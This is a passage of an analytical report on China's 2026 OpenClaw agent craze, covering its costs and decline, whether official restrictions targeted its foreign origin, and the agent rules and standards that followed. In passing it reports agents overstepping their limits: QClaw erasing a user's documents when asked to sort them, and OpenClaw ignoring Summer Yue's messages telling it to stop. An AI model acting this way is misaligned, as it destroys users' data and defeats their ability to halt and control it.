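Even at Chinese prices, many people found OpenClaw expensive. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) translates a complaint by the technology blogger Yuan Guoxing, who listed the costs of "raising a lobster":

- a Mac Mini, the small Apple computer that many people bought for OpenClaw, at 4,300 yuan or more, or a rented server at 50 to 200 yuan a month
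- tokens for a cheap Chinese model, at 30 to 80 yuan a month for very light use
- tokens for serious work, at tens of yuan a day and sometimes over a hundred
- tokens for a leading foreign model, at several hundred yuan a day

Yuan's figures are one blogger's estimates, but a rough calculation shows how an agent can cost money even when idle. If OpenClaw contacts the model every 30 minutes and sends 10,000 tokens each time, it uses 480,000 tokens a day. At about 10 yuan per million tokens, the price that Longgang's data company put on its free tokens, this costs almost 5 yuan a day, or about 145 yuan a month. An American model that charges five to twenty times as much would cost between 24 and 96 yuan a day.

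The agent also disappointed people who could afford it. 凤凰网 says it handled simple, fixed routines well but often failed when the layout of a web page or document changed. Users then had to adjust the agent's skills, and many found that this took longer than doing the job by hand.

Technicians made money first by installing OpenClaw and then by removing it. One Beijing programmer's installation sideline grew within weeks into a business with more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders. By early April, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2026), people in the same trade had moved on to removing the program and recovering files it had deleted. The columnist attributed much of the craze to fear of missing out. No figures are available for how many people paid for removal. Those who did were probably the least technical customers, since people who had installed OpenClaw themselves could usually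 remove it without help.

Employers were divided. Yin Tongyue of Chery, who asked staff to wait for training, told Bloomberg that people should embrace new things but "not follow the crowd blindly", The Star reported. Steinberger, by contrast, told Bloomberg that employees at many Chinese companies might lose their jobs for not using OpenClaw, while those at some American companies might lose theirs for using it. These remarks are little evidence of how common each policy was, but Chery's caution was at least partly about training and was not a rejection of agents.

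### Why did interest cool?

The Chinese warnings cannot be the main reason for a worldwide decline, although enough of OpenClaw's users were Chinese that their departure would have lowered the worldwide figures. OpenClaw also became more expensive for many people outside China. On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their Claude allowance for OpenClaw, and 虎嗅网 says this doubled the cost for users who switched to paying by the token. Steinberger has since admitted that relying so heavily on Anthropic's models was a mistake.

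But Anthropic's decision should have hurt OpenClaw more in America than in China, where Anthropic does not offer its models. If China lost its lead anyway, something else must have had a larger effect there. The cause could have been the warnings or competition from Chinese products, or the Chinese craze may have attracted more people who had no lasting use for an agent.

Most accounts blame OpenClaw's decline on the product and its rivals. Capelouto attributes it largely to difficult installation and high token costs. 快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026), on a Chinese technology site, also mentions difficult installation and adds that Chinese companies were offering more convenient agents with their own models built in. It dates the collapse using Google search interest, which peaked in March, fell sharply in April and was near zero by July. Google's search engine is blocked in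 mainland China, so these figures mostly reflect interest elsewhere. None of these explanations is based on a survey of people who stopped using OpenClaw, and Chinese outlets may be reluctant to say that official warnings caused a popular product's decline.

QClaw's history suggests that cost and installation were not the only problems. It installed with one click and most people used it for free, yet 凤凰网 reports that regular use dropped quickly once the novelty wore off. On 24 September Tencent announced that it would close QClaw on 24 December and let users move their data to WorkBuddy, citing an adjustment to its business. WorkBuddy serves offices and small companies, which are more likely to pay, and it had been competing inside Tencent with QClaw and a third agent, Marvis.

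Meanwhile, demand for WorkBuddy was growing. At the end of August, Tencent urgently added capacity for it as calls to a new model surged, according to 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨OpenClaw 2.0正式发布* (2026). Some people who gave up OpenClaw had therefore probably moved to other agents, but no one has published figures on how many.

The warnings may have encouraged that move. Global Voices says they drove many users to Chinese versions, which people considered safer or easier to control. Others kept using OpenClaw but took precautions. Ryan Xie, a teacher in the southern city of Jiangmen who used it to make slides and fill in forms, told Bloomberg that security was a worry and that the solution was to run it in a container with rules restricting what it could do. Both responses are much better for AI Plus than users giving up on agents.

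These causes are hard to separate because the official warnings, the first large bills and the Chinese alternatives all reached users within a few weeks in March, and interest fell in April. Comparing state banks with private companies that do similar work would help, since both faced the same prices and could buy the same products, but only the banks were subject to the notices. Neither the banks nor their regulators have published how many employees used OpenClaw before March or how many stopped.

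## Was OpenClaw restricted because it was foreign?

In March and April 2026, just after the notices warned state employees about OpenClaw, two of China's large state banks announced their own "Claw" agents. This looks like favouritism towards Chinese software, but it could also be a careful bank's response to a risky new technology.

On balance, security explains the March notices better than OpenClaw's foreign origin does, though origin had more influence on what replaced OpenClaw and on the disputes later in the year. If security was the reason for the notices, Chinese-made agents with the same access to files and accounts should have faced the same limits, and organisations abroad should have restricted OpenClaw too, even those with no objection to its origin. If origin was the reason, the state sector should have let in Chinese agents, even equally risky ones, while keeping OpenClaw out.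 Both motives can operate at once, since officials may think a program dangerous and also trust it less because a foreigner wrote it.

### What counts as foreign?

OpenClaw's creator is an Austrian who works for an American company, but anyone in China can copy the code, change it and run it on a Chinese server. OpenClaw works with American models such as Claude and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, as a beginner's guide from Tsinghua University Press explains. "Foreign" could therefore describe the agent's author, the model's maker or the place where the data goes.

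| Set-up | Who wrote the agent | Whose model it uses | Where the user's data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with Claude | Steinberger and other contributors | American | Abroad |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek's online service | The same | Chinese | To a Chinese company |
| OpenClaw with a DeepSeek model on the user's own server | The same | Chinese | Nowhere, unless the agent sends it out |
| A Chinese company's version of OpenClaw with its own model | The same, with Chinese changes | Chinese | To that company, if the model runs in its cloud |
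| An agent written in China and run on a bank's own servers | Chinese developers | Usually Chinese | Nowhere, unless the agent sends it out |

A rule against sending data abroad would affect only people who connected OpenClaw to a foreign model or another foreign service. The March notices, as Bloomberg's sources described them, made no exception for OpenClaw with a Chinese model, so the fear of data reaching American companies cannot have been the only motive. It may still have been one, because a general ban would be a practical way to stop data from going abroad. An IT department can check whether a program is installed much more easily than it can check which model the program has used.

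Other official bodies distinguished between the agent and the model. Longgang's draft would have paid for OpenClaw systems but refunded model fees only for leading domestic models. An article on the state-media site Huanqiu about "domestic AI applications" begins with the craze for raising lobsters and then covers Chinese products that connect to OpenClaw. The article evidently does not treat the whole trend as foreign, even though OpenClaw's code is.

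MIIT's own advice is strong evidence that OpenClaw's foreign origin was not the main concern. On the day Bloomberg reported the notices, the ministry used its vulnerability database to tell users to install the latest official version of OpenClaw from official channels, which meant getting it from the foreign project. If the ministry had been worried mainly about foreign authorship, it could have recommended one of the several Chinese versions already available.

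### Restrictions outside China

South Korean companies restricted OpenClaw a month before the March notices. On 9 February, Seo (2026) reported in *AI Freely Controls Computers* that the internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told employees not to use it at work. Kakao banned it on its internal network and work devices, saying it wanted to protect its information assets.

Naver and Kakao's restrictions on OpenClaw do not rule out distrust of foreign software, because OpenClaw is foreign in South Korea too. Both companies had also barred DeepSeek for work in February 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Line Yahoo Issue 'DeepSeek Usage Ban' Order* interpreted that decision as a precaution against leaks, because DeepSeek collected a lot of information and stored it in China. The companies thus restricted DeepSeek because of where its data went and OpenClaw because of what it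 could access on a computer.

American organisations provide a better test, because some of them restricted American agents along with OpenClaw. UCLA Health, a Californian hospital group, tells staff in its *Note on Agentic AI Tools* that neither OpenClaw nor similar tools from Anthropic and OpenAI are authorised. The note calls the level of access that such tools need "inherently dangerous". Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026) says that OpenClaw is not appropriate for a standard personal or work computer, and advises organisations that have to evaluate it to do so in full isolation. Microsoft had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, because it is a major shareholder in OpenAI, which had hired Steinberger days earlier.

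From 7 May, the University of Helsinki prohibited OpenClaw only on the devices it manages, citing ethics, information security and data protection. The strictest March notices went further and also covered some personal phones. The university's ban includes IronClaw, ZeroClaw, Nanobot and similar agents, because an open-source project can change its name and reappear in new versions (University of Helsinki, 2026). Researchers can apply for permission to study OpenClaw, but only in an isolated environment, using special accounts with limited rights and public or artificial data. The university had already found copies on its computers but knew of no damage.

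Hong Kong's government is a weaker comparison because it answers to Beijing. On 16 March its technology secretary, Sun Dong, said that the Digital Policy Office had reminded all departments not to install OpenClaw on computers connected to government networks, according to the city's public broadcaster, RTHK (2026). The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026) notes that mainland authorities had already warned about the program. But Hong Kong has also restricted the Chinese app WeChat. In 2024 it barred most civil servants from using WeChat, WhatsApp and Google Drive on work computers, though managers could approve exceptions, according to ABC News' *Hong Kong bars services like WhatsApp and Google Drive from government computers*.

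These cases show that an organisation could reasonably restrict OpenClaw for security reasons alone, but not that Beijing did, because a security risk can also be used as an excuse.

Some abroad saw no need for a ban. Singapore's cybersecurity agency published an advisory. In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) described its software that lets IT departments find OpenClaw on their computers and limit what it can do. Microsoft profits when companies use agents under its supervision, but these controls still weaken the case for a permanent ban.

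Like the Chinese authorities, Kakao both restricted OpenClaw and supported its use, limiting it on company work devices but letting customers connect it to PlayMCP, Kakao's platform for AI tools. According to Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw*, the platform includes Kakao's calendar, maps, gifts and music services. Kakao may have considered the agent too risky for its own staff but still wanted the business it could bring.

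### Which agents the state banks let in

In March, Agricultural Bank of China's chairman, Gu Shu, announced the bank's agent, ABCClaw. Jiang (2026), in *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions*, reports that the agent helps staff who arrange loans by processing data on green projects, checking information from different sources and drafting due diligence reports. By mid-April, Postal Savings Bank of China had introduced PSBC-Claw, which monitors information around the clock and sends alerts. The bank was using it internally for tasks such as early risk warnings, and planned to extend it to administration, operations and credit.

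Jiang describes PSBC-Claw as an adaptation of JiuwenClaw, an agent built on the open-source agent platform openJiuwen. PSBC-Claw therefore does not appear to be a version of OpenClaw, despite the headline. The article does not cover what ABCClaw is built on.

Banks that had been warned about OpenClaw adopted Chinese agents, as would be expected if OpenClaw was restricted because it was foreign. But the banks' agents did not have the same access as OpenClaw on an office computer. Postal Savings Bank says it controls which data PSBC-Claw can reach, which skills it can use and what it produces. Analysts told Jiang that banks cannot just install an open-source agent and must run it privately with stronger safeguards. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, objected to OpenClaw's broad default privileges and weak security settings, and did not mention where it came from.

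Financial regulators gave similar public reasons. The National Internet Finance Association, an industry body that the central bank supports, issued a risk alert about OpenClaw (Du, 2026, *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector*). The alert warned of data breaches, financial losses and compliance problems, because financial firms handle customers' money and personal financial data.

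The ideal test would compare OpenClaw with a Chinese agent that had the same access on the same clerk's computer. QClaw comes close, since it ran on the user's own machine and could delete files there, but nobody has reported whether the March notices covered it. According to ThePrint's copy of the Bloomberg report, employees had to tell superiors if they had installed "related apps", which could mean Chinese versions of OpenClaw or just programs that work with it. If a bank banned OpenClaw but allowed QClaw on the same computers, that would be good evidence of discrimination by origin. Without the text of the notices, it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

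Published guidance in China covered OpenClaw and similar tools as a class. Freshfields, an international law firm, describes late-March draft guidelines on "OpenClaw-type" tools from TC260, the national standards committee. The UCAS checklist applies to "OpenClaw and other open-source AI agents", wherever they come from. This fits the security explanation, although public guidance may differ from private orders to officials.

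Futian's "Government Lobster" may be evidence that the state sector would accept OpenClaw's foreign code if a Chinese company adapted it, but it is unclear how much of the system's code comes from OpenClaw and how much the supplier wrote. The supplier's chief scientist, Xiao Yanghua, told China Daily that the system's core architecture had been public on GitHub since mid-January, about two weeks before OpenClaw got its current name.

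### DeepSeek and earlier limits on foreign technology

The state sector had welcomed DeepSeek, a Chinese AI product, much more quickly a year earlier. Within weeks of the R1 model's release in January 2025, local governments and state-owned companies across China were announcing that they had installed it. Futian used DeepSeek for the first version of its digital employee that year. There is no known wave of warnings to state employees about DeepSeek comparable to the one about OpenClaw.

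DeepSeek had security problems too. In late January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found one of its databases open to the internet, with users' chat histories inside. But the database belonged to DeepSeek's online service, so the flaw would not affect a government office that downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. A chatbot also cannot delete a folder or send an email unless someone connects it to tools. The state sector may therefore have treated DeepSeek and OpenClaw differently because of national preference, because one is a model and the other an agent, or for both reasons.

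Taiwan's treatment of DeepSeek is a clearer example of a restriction based on origin. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reasoned that DeepSeek was a risk to national cybersecurity because it was a Chinese product, which raised concerns about data crossing borders and leaking. The ministry's principles for restricting such products date from 2019. No update could make DeepSeek acceptable under this reasoning. The Chinese agencies that warned about OpenClaw listed weak default settings, malicious skills and flaws in the code, all of which someone could in theory fix.

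Beijing does not always publish its reasons, though, and it has often restricted foreign technology:

- **Cars.** In 2021 the Chinese military barred Tesla cars from some of its sites because of worries about their cameras.
- **Phones.** In 2023 some government agencies told staff not to use iPhones and other foreign phones at work. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that China had issued no law or regulation against buying or using them.
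- **Cybersecurity software.** In January 2026, Reuters reported that authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms.

State bodies passed on the phone restrictions privately and with varying strictness, as they did the March notices, but the phone restrictions were more clearly based on origin. Chinese smartphones have cameras, microphones and internet connections just as iPhones do, yet these agencies objected to foreign brands. The order on cybersecurity software went further by covering private companies and targeting products by their makers' nationality. Given this history, many officials would probably have been suspicious of a foreign agent even if its default settings had been excellent.

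Tesla's case is more ambiguous. In 2024, after China's car industry association found that models made in Shanghai met its data-security requirements, some local authorities lifted their restrictions, and Jiangsu province put the Model Y on a list of cars that officials could buy. Tesla was still an American company, but these authorities now accepted where it built the cars and stored their data. By similar reasoning, a state bank could run OpenClaw's code on its own servers with a Chinese model while keeping the original version off office computers.

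### The dispute over Claude Code

Foreign origin played a larger part when China restricted Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, in the summer of 2026. Anthropic bars users in China from its services, along with Chinese companies and the foreign businesses they own. Many Chinese programmers used Claude Code anyway, often through resellers.

At the end of June, developers found that Claude Code checked a computer's time zone and proxy settings, which can reveal that a user is in China, and added subtle markers to the text it sent to Anthropic. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, called this tracking an experiment launched in March to stop abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He said Anthropic had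 since introduced stronger measures and had been planning to remove the tracking.

Alibaba was the first big company known to react. According to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, the company banned Claude Code at work and told staff to use its own programming tool, Qoder. The ban took effect on 10 July. *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns* (Hsiao, 2026) adds that employees had to remove Claude models from company computers. This second order went beyond the flaw that developers had found, which was the hidden markers in Claude Code.

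Alibaba's ban on Claude Code is weak evidence of Beijing's motives, because the company had commercial and legal reasons to avoid the tool even without official pressure. It had a rival product to promote, and in June Anthropic had accused it of the largest known distillation attack on Claude.

MIIT's vulnerability database followed with an alert in the second week of July. Chang (2026) reports in *Beyond Claude Code* that it warned of a "back door" in several versions, which could send users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent. It urged Chinese organisations to uninstall those versions or upgrade to fixed ones. As with OpenClaw four months earlier, the ministry's public advice let people keep using the foreign product once they had updated it, which an alert based purely on origin would not have done.

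Reports from the same month described a stricter order requiring a state-owned company in Shandong to replace Claude Code with domestic tools. If those reports are accurate, the order is better evidence that foreign origin was a motive than anything known about the March notices, because it allowed no upgrade and specified Chinese replacements. But it concerned one company, and it came after Anthropic had been caught marking Chinese users. Cai Peng, a Beijing cybersecurity lawyer, told Chang that more Chinese companies would abandon foreign AI tools because of both security and the country's push for technological self-reliance.

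American restrictions were also part of the cause. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. SBS Star's *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* notes that the order covered even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access returned on 1 July, but foreign customers had seen how quickly they could lose it. American banks were also cutting off staff in Hong Kong. JPMorganChase blocked Claude for its employees there in June, as Crosman (2026) reported in *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*, and Goldman Sachs had done the same in April.

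A Chinese state company that depended on Claude Code in July 2026 could lose access without notice, because Anthropic prohibited such companies from using it and had been trying to detect them. Its managers would have had good reasons to switch even if they did not care where software came from. OpenClaw had none of these problems, because its licence lets anyone use it and its users can choose a Chinese model.

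In August, pressure reportedly grew on Chinese services that resold access to foreign models. Anthropic had aimed its March experiment partly at the same trade, so it and Beijing had a common interest. A reseller that offers the public a foreign model without filing it with the regulator also risks breaking China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Beijing's dislike of foreign models is therefore only one possible reason for the pressure, and that dislike would not affect OpenClaw users who relied on Chinese models.

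### The Manus case

Nationality was central to Beijing's order to reverse the sale of Manus, which makes an AI agent of the same name. Manus began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The order came after China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on exports, technology transfer and investment abroad.

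These rules have little to do with whether an agent might delete a user's files. Beijing objected to an American company acquiring an agent that Chinese engineers had developed, even though the business had already left China. PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* (2026) describes a similar concern in July, when Beijing was reportedly considering banning overseas access to China's most advanced models.

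The Manus order is weak evidence that the March notices restricted OpenClaw for being foreign, because OpenClaw took no Chinese technology or company abroad. The order does suggest that Beijing regards agents as a strategic technology and wants some of them under Chinese control. That would give state banks a reason to prefer an agent like PSBC-Claw even if OpenClaw became much safer. Chinese companies are unlikely to lose OpenClaw, because nobody can take back the code they have already copied, and they can fix it themselves if the foreign developers stop providing security updates.

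## What rules for AI agents followed?

On 8 May 2026, about two months after the March notices, the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission issued China's first national policy document on AI agents. Its title translates as "Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents" (the Agent Opinions). The Agent Opinions never mention OpenClaw. They cover which decisions users should keep for themselves, how closely officials should supervise different uses, and where the government wants agents to spread. They carry no penalties and do not settle who pays when an agent causes damage.

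### Who decides, the user or the agent?

According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the framework defines agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". OpenClaw has all five capabilities. Because the definition depends on what the software can do, it covers a free program on a home computer as well as a product like Tencent's WorkBuddy. DigiChina's *Lexicon* found that earlier Chinese documents used several terms for agents, including two in a single 2024 CAICT report.

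Item 6 of the Agent Opinions divides decisions into three classes:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorises them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Even in the last class, users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and the final say over it. The agent must also stay within the authority the user gave it.

Item 6 gives no examples, so someone still has to decide where each action belongs. Geopolitechs lists difficult cases, including making payments, deleting files, emailing customers and approving loans. QClaw clearly went beyond the request to sort Luo's documents when it erased them, so it would have broken the principle if the Agent Opinions had existed in March.

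It is also hard for users to exercise a final say over a fast program, as Summer Yue found when her messages telling OpenClaw to stop had no effect. Item 2 may be more useful to such users, because it calls for tools that detect and block an agent's improper behaviour and help users recover from it.

### Two tiers of oversight

Item 11 sorts agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and each sector's regulator decide which uses to allow. They can require companies to file their agents with the authorities, have them tested, and recall faulty ones. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the government relies on companies to assess themselves and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to set rules.

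Suppose a company in Hefei buys an AI assistant to sort its employees' email. Because this is office work, it would normally fall into the lower tier, and the supplier would check its own product against the rules. The company might let the assistant label newsletters on its own, require a click before it deletes or sends anything, and let only staff accept contracts. The Agent Opinions do not require this particular division of tasks.

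An email assistant may not be low-risk, however, because it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. MIIT's vulnerability database had also warned in March about intrusions through office agents, so the lower tier seems to include one of the uses that had worried officials most. The same assistant might belong in the upper tier if a ministry or bank used it, but the text doesn't specify whether the tier depends on the task or the workplace.

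An agent that approves loans is a clearer case. The Agent Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects finance to be among them. The CAC and the financial regulators would first have to decide whether an agent may approve loans. If they allowed it, the bank or its supplier would probably have to file the agent and have it tested. If it later turned out to reject sound borrowers, the regulators could order a recall. A bank can switch off an agent that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall the copies of OpenClaw on private computers.

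The loan officer is the agent's user here, so item 6 gives the bank the final say and doesn't protect the applicant. The applicant's protection comes from Article 24 of an older law, the Personal Information Protection Law, which lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them and refuse decisions made by software alone.

In June, Xinhua's website and CAICT issued a more specific guide, which grades assistant agents on five levels. As Xinhua reported, it says that a person must review any operation involving money in financial services. An agent could prepare a loan, but a member of staff would have to release it. Agricultural Bank's ABCClaw, which drafts due diligence reports, already works within that limit. The guide is not an official standard, and Xinhua's website has a commercial interest in it, because the guide recommends that agents draw on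 authoritative sources of knowledge and the website offers one.

The upper tier was still largely a plan in December. Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar, wrote in Legal Daily on 4 December that the new national informatisation plan for 2026 to 2030 called for better assessment and filing of agents. This suggests that the filing system for agents was not yet complete. Regulators also do not appear to have published a list of permitted uses in finance or any other sensitive sector.

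### Nineteen fields of use

Only ten of the 38 numbered items in the Agent Opinions come under the heading of security. Four concern technology and standards, five concern building an industry, and the other nineteen each describe a field where the government wants agents:

- **Science:** research, and research and development support.
- **Industry:** manufacturing, energy and resources, transport, agriculture and finance.
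- **Consumption:** phones and other devices, culture and tourism, and commercial services.
- **Public welfare:** education, healthcare, human resources and information services.
- **Social governance:** government services, the courts, public safety, cities, and bidding for contracts.

Counting items is a crude measure, since one item on recalls could cost companies more than several on tourism. But the balance matches how officials presented the document. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) covers security in one short sentence, as one of four areas.

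Many of the nineteen fields are also likely to count as sensitive. The government wants agents to read medical scans, review evidence for courts and help decide administrative applications, where mistakes could do serious harm. In finance, it wants them to spot risks in credit approval, a smaller role than approving credit. Under the document, officials should proceed "from the easy to the difficult and step by step", in Sinocism's translation.

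Two items relate to Beijing's concern with stability. The item on human resources promotes agents for job placement, training and recovering unpaid wages, but does not discuss workers whom agents might replace. The item on information services lists "public opinion guidance" as a task for agents. Officials thus saw agents as a way to manage society as well as a risk to it.

To help agents spread, the document also calls for agent app stores, pilot projects, shared industry data and events that match suppliers with customers. It encourages Chinese open-source communities to work on agents. This approach is largely consistent with the OpenClaw subsidies that city officials drafted in March, except that those subsidies lacked security conditions.

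### Guidance and binding rules

Chinese ministries make binding law through departmental rules, which they usually call "measures" or "provisions" and issue as numbered orders. "Opinions" rank lower. They tell officials what their superiors want, but under the Administrative Penalty Law they cannot create fines or other penalties. A company would not break the law just by ignoring the Agent Opinions.

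A company might still break an older law. According to the law firm Reed Smith, regulators are likely to treat an agent offered to customers or suppliers as a service to the public. The company would then have to file its algorithm and its generative AI service with the authorities. If it did not, it could face fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) or an order to shut down. The Agent Opinions may also influence how regulators apply such laws, since officials now have an agreed text on what a responsible supplier should do.

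The Agent Opinions have no effective date and no enforcement clause, so claims that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026 are wrong. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a policy tracker, lists only one event for the document, its adoption on 8 May. The July date belongs to separate rules on human-like AI services, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms. The two documents are easy to confuse because the same three bodies helped issue both, and lawyer Sarah Zhao's *China's new AI rules* presented them, along with ethics guidelines, as developments of July 2026.

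The measures on human-like AI are binding. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April as Order No. 21, according to the translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in order to offer continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend or partner. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

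- Providers must assess the safety of a service and report to the provincial cyberspace authority before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- They may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18.
- They must remind people every two hours how long they have been using the service.
- App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it.

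If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health.

In early July, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would withdraw their custom agents. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Doubao planned to remove the feature on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. Qwen would disable human-like and user-made agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. Doubao cited "product function adjustments", but two rivals are unlikely to have chosen the same day by coincidence.

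Unlike OpenClaw, most of these "agents" were chatbots that people had set up to act as a tutor, an assistant or a fictional character with a fixed personality. The measures exclude work assistants, customer service and educational tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, so they do not cover an OpenClaw installation that chases invoices. Doubao and Qwen therefore removed more than the measures required, perhaps because it was too difficult to tell which of their users' many agents were companions. 第一财经 reported that users complained the removal was indiscriminate and suggested identity checks instead.

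The fines cannot explain such caution, since 100,000 yuan is trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba. An order to stop the service, or an app store's refusal to list it, would have cost them far more. The Agent Opinions also warn about emotional dependence among children and the elderly, but the two companies kept custom agents on Doubao and Qwen for two months after 8 May, until a binding deadline approached.

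### Standards and industry pacts

Technical standards could eventually make the Agent Opinions' principles precise enough to test. By early December 2026 the main efforts had reached these stages:

| Step | Date in 2026 | Status in early December | Must companies comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's practice guide on OpenClaw-like agents | March | Draft, with no final version known | No |
| TC260's AI safety working group | 20 March | Set up, with agents among its priorities for 2026 | Not a rule |
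| CAICT's trials of agents like OpenClaw | Planned in March | No published results known | No |
| National standards on agent identity and connections | June | Published | No |
| Personal information pact | July | 31 companies among the first signatories | Only by their own promise |
| Draft security requirements for how agents interact | 29 July | Draft, with no final version known | No |
| Mandatory standard on agent security | July | Approved for drafting, with no draft known | Yes, once in force |
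| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September | Published | No |
| Planned industry standards on agent interfaces | By October | MIIT had consulted on the plan | Not yet in existence |
| Agent self-discipline convention | 4 November | Published, with 20 founders | Only by their own promise |

TC260's practice guide is the closest to what OpenClaw users needed in March. AI Safety in China reports that the draft covers installation, configuration, use and removal, and how to choose a cloud service. Reed Smith links it to "shadow agents", which employees install without permission. The firm advises companies to register each approved agent, its location, the person responsible and the data it can reach, and to scan their networks for unapproved ones. This would give employers the kind of information that some state bodies had to collect quickly when they received the March notices.

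The June standards instead cover how agents made by different companies can recognise and work with each other. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, describes the result as an identity system in which an agent would have an identity code linked to an account, and credentials that other systems can check. If a traveller's agent tried to book a room through a hotel's agent, each could verify the other before exchanging any details. If the booking went wrong, records could show who was behind each agent. The Wire China had reported in March that officials were discussing such an identity number, and by June there was a technical design for one.

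But the standards do not oblige anyone to use that design, and a person who installs OpenClaw at home does not have to obtain a code for it. 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) describes them as guiding technical documents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. The "Z" marks a document that is weaker than either a mandatory or a recommended national standard. The newspaper counted eight documents in the series, while 赵 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布*, counted seven. In July Han Xia, a senior member of an MIIT advisory committee, told a conference that identity protocols were still not uniform. In November Ao Li, CAICT's vice-president, told 科技日报 that connections between agents from different companies were still undergoing technical validation.

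The mandatory standard would have much more force, because China's Standardization Law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that don't meet mandatory standards. Its working title is "Basic security requirements for agent applications". Xinhua reports that the CAC is in charge and that China Mobile, CNCERT and a state standards institute are leading the drafting. The standard is meant to turn broad security principles into requirements that laboratories can test, and to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and decisions about market access.

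The standard will cover agents offered to the public. That should include successors to QClaw, though QClaw itself will probably never have to meet the standard because Tencent is closing the product. A bank's internal loan agent may fall outside the standard, and the original OpenClaw may too, depending on how the drafters treat free software downloaded from a foreign project.

The day after Xinhua's report, China's cybersecurity standard setters published draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) notes that a planned mandatory standard would extend Chinese AI governance beyond content and training data to systems that act autonomously. MIIT consulted on narrower industry standards in the autumn. DoNews lists projects on agent interfaces and the security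 of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is broader and includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Its preface says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that cybersecurity risks can now spread into the physical world. The framework is voluntary, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. A company that ignores it could therefore have trouble with regulators later.

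The industry pacts correspond to item 13 of the Agent Opinions, which encourages companies to write rules for themselves. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's Volcano Engine were among those that signed the July pact, which covers how agents collect and use personal data. CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others launched the broader November convention at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Its founders agreed to accept oversight from industry associations and the public, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026), which mentions no penalty for breaking the convention.

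The November convention addresses some of the problems officials identified in March. Its signatories promise to monitor agents, halt abnormal behaviour and try to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president, told Science and Technology Daily that the company's approach included automatically blocking dangerous operations and using backups to prevent accidental losses. The convention may encourage other companies to adopt similar protections, but because it is an industry pact, customers could not easily sue a company for breaking its promises.

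### How much of this did OpenClaw cause?

OpenClaw clearly prompted TC260's practice guide and CAICT's planned trials, which were about OpenClaw and agents like it. Most of the other steps grew out of earlier work. More than 80 organisations called for common agent protocols at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2025, and the first companies to pilot them were chosen that December, when OpenClaw was a few weeks old. Framework 3.0 was the third version in three years.

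CAICT was also working on agent safety before the craze. On 10 February it published a new version of its AI safety benchmark that added tests for agents and for frontier risks such as deception and loss of control. AI Safety in China reports that 13 Chinese companies signed safety commitments on agents earlier that month. The human-like measures arose separately, from regulators' worries about addiction to AI companions and harm to children.

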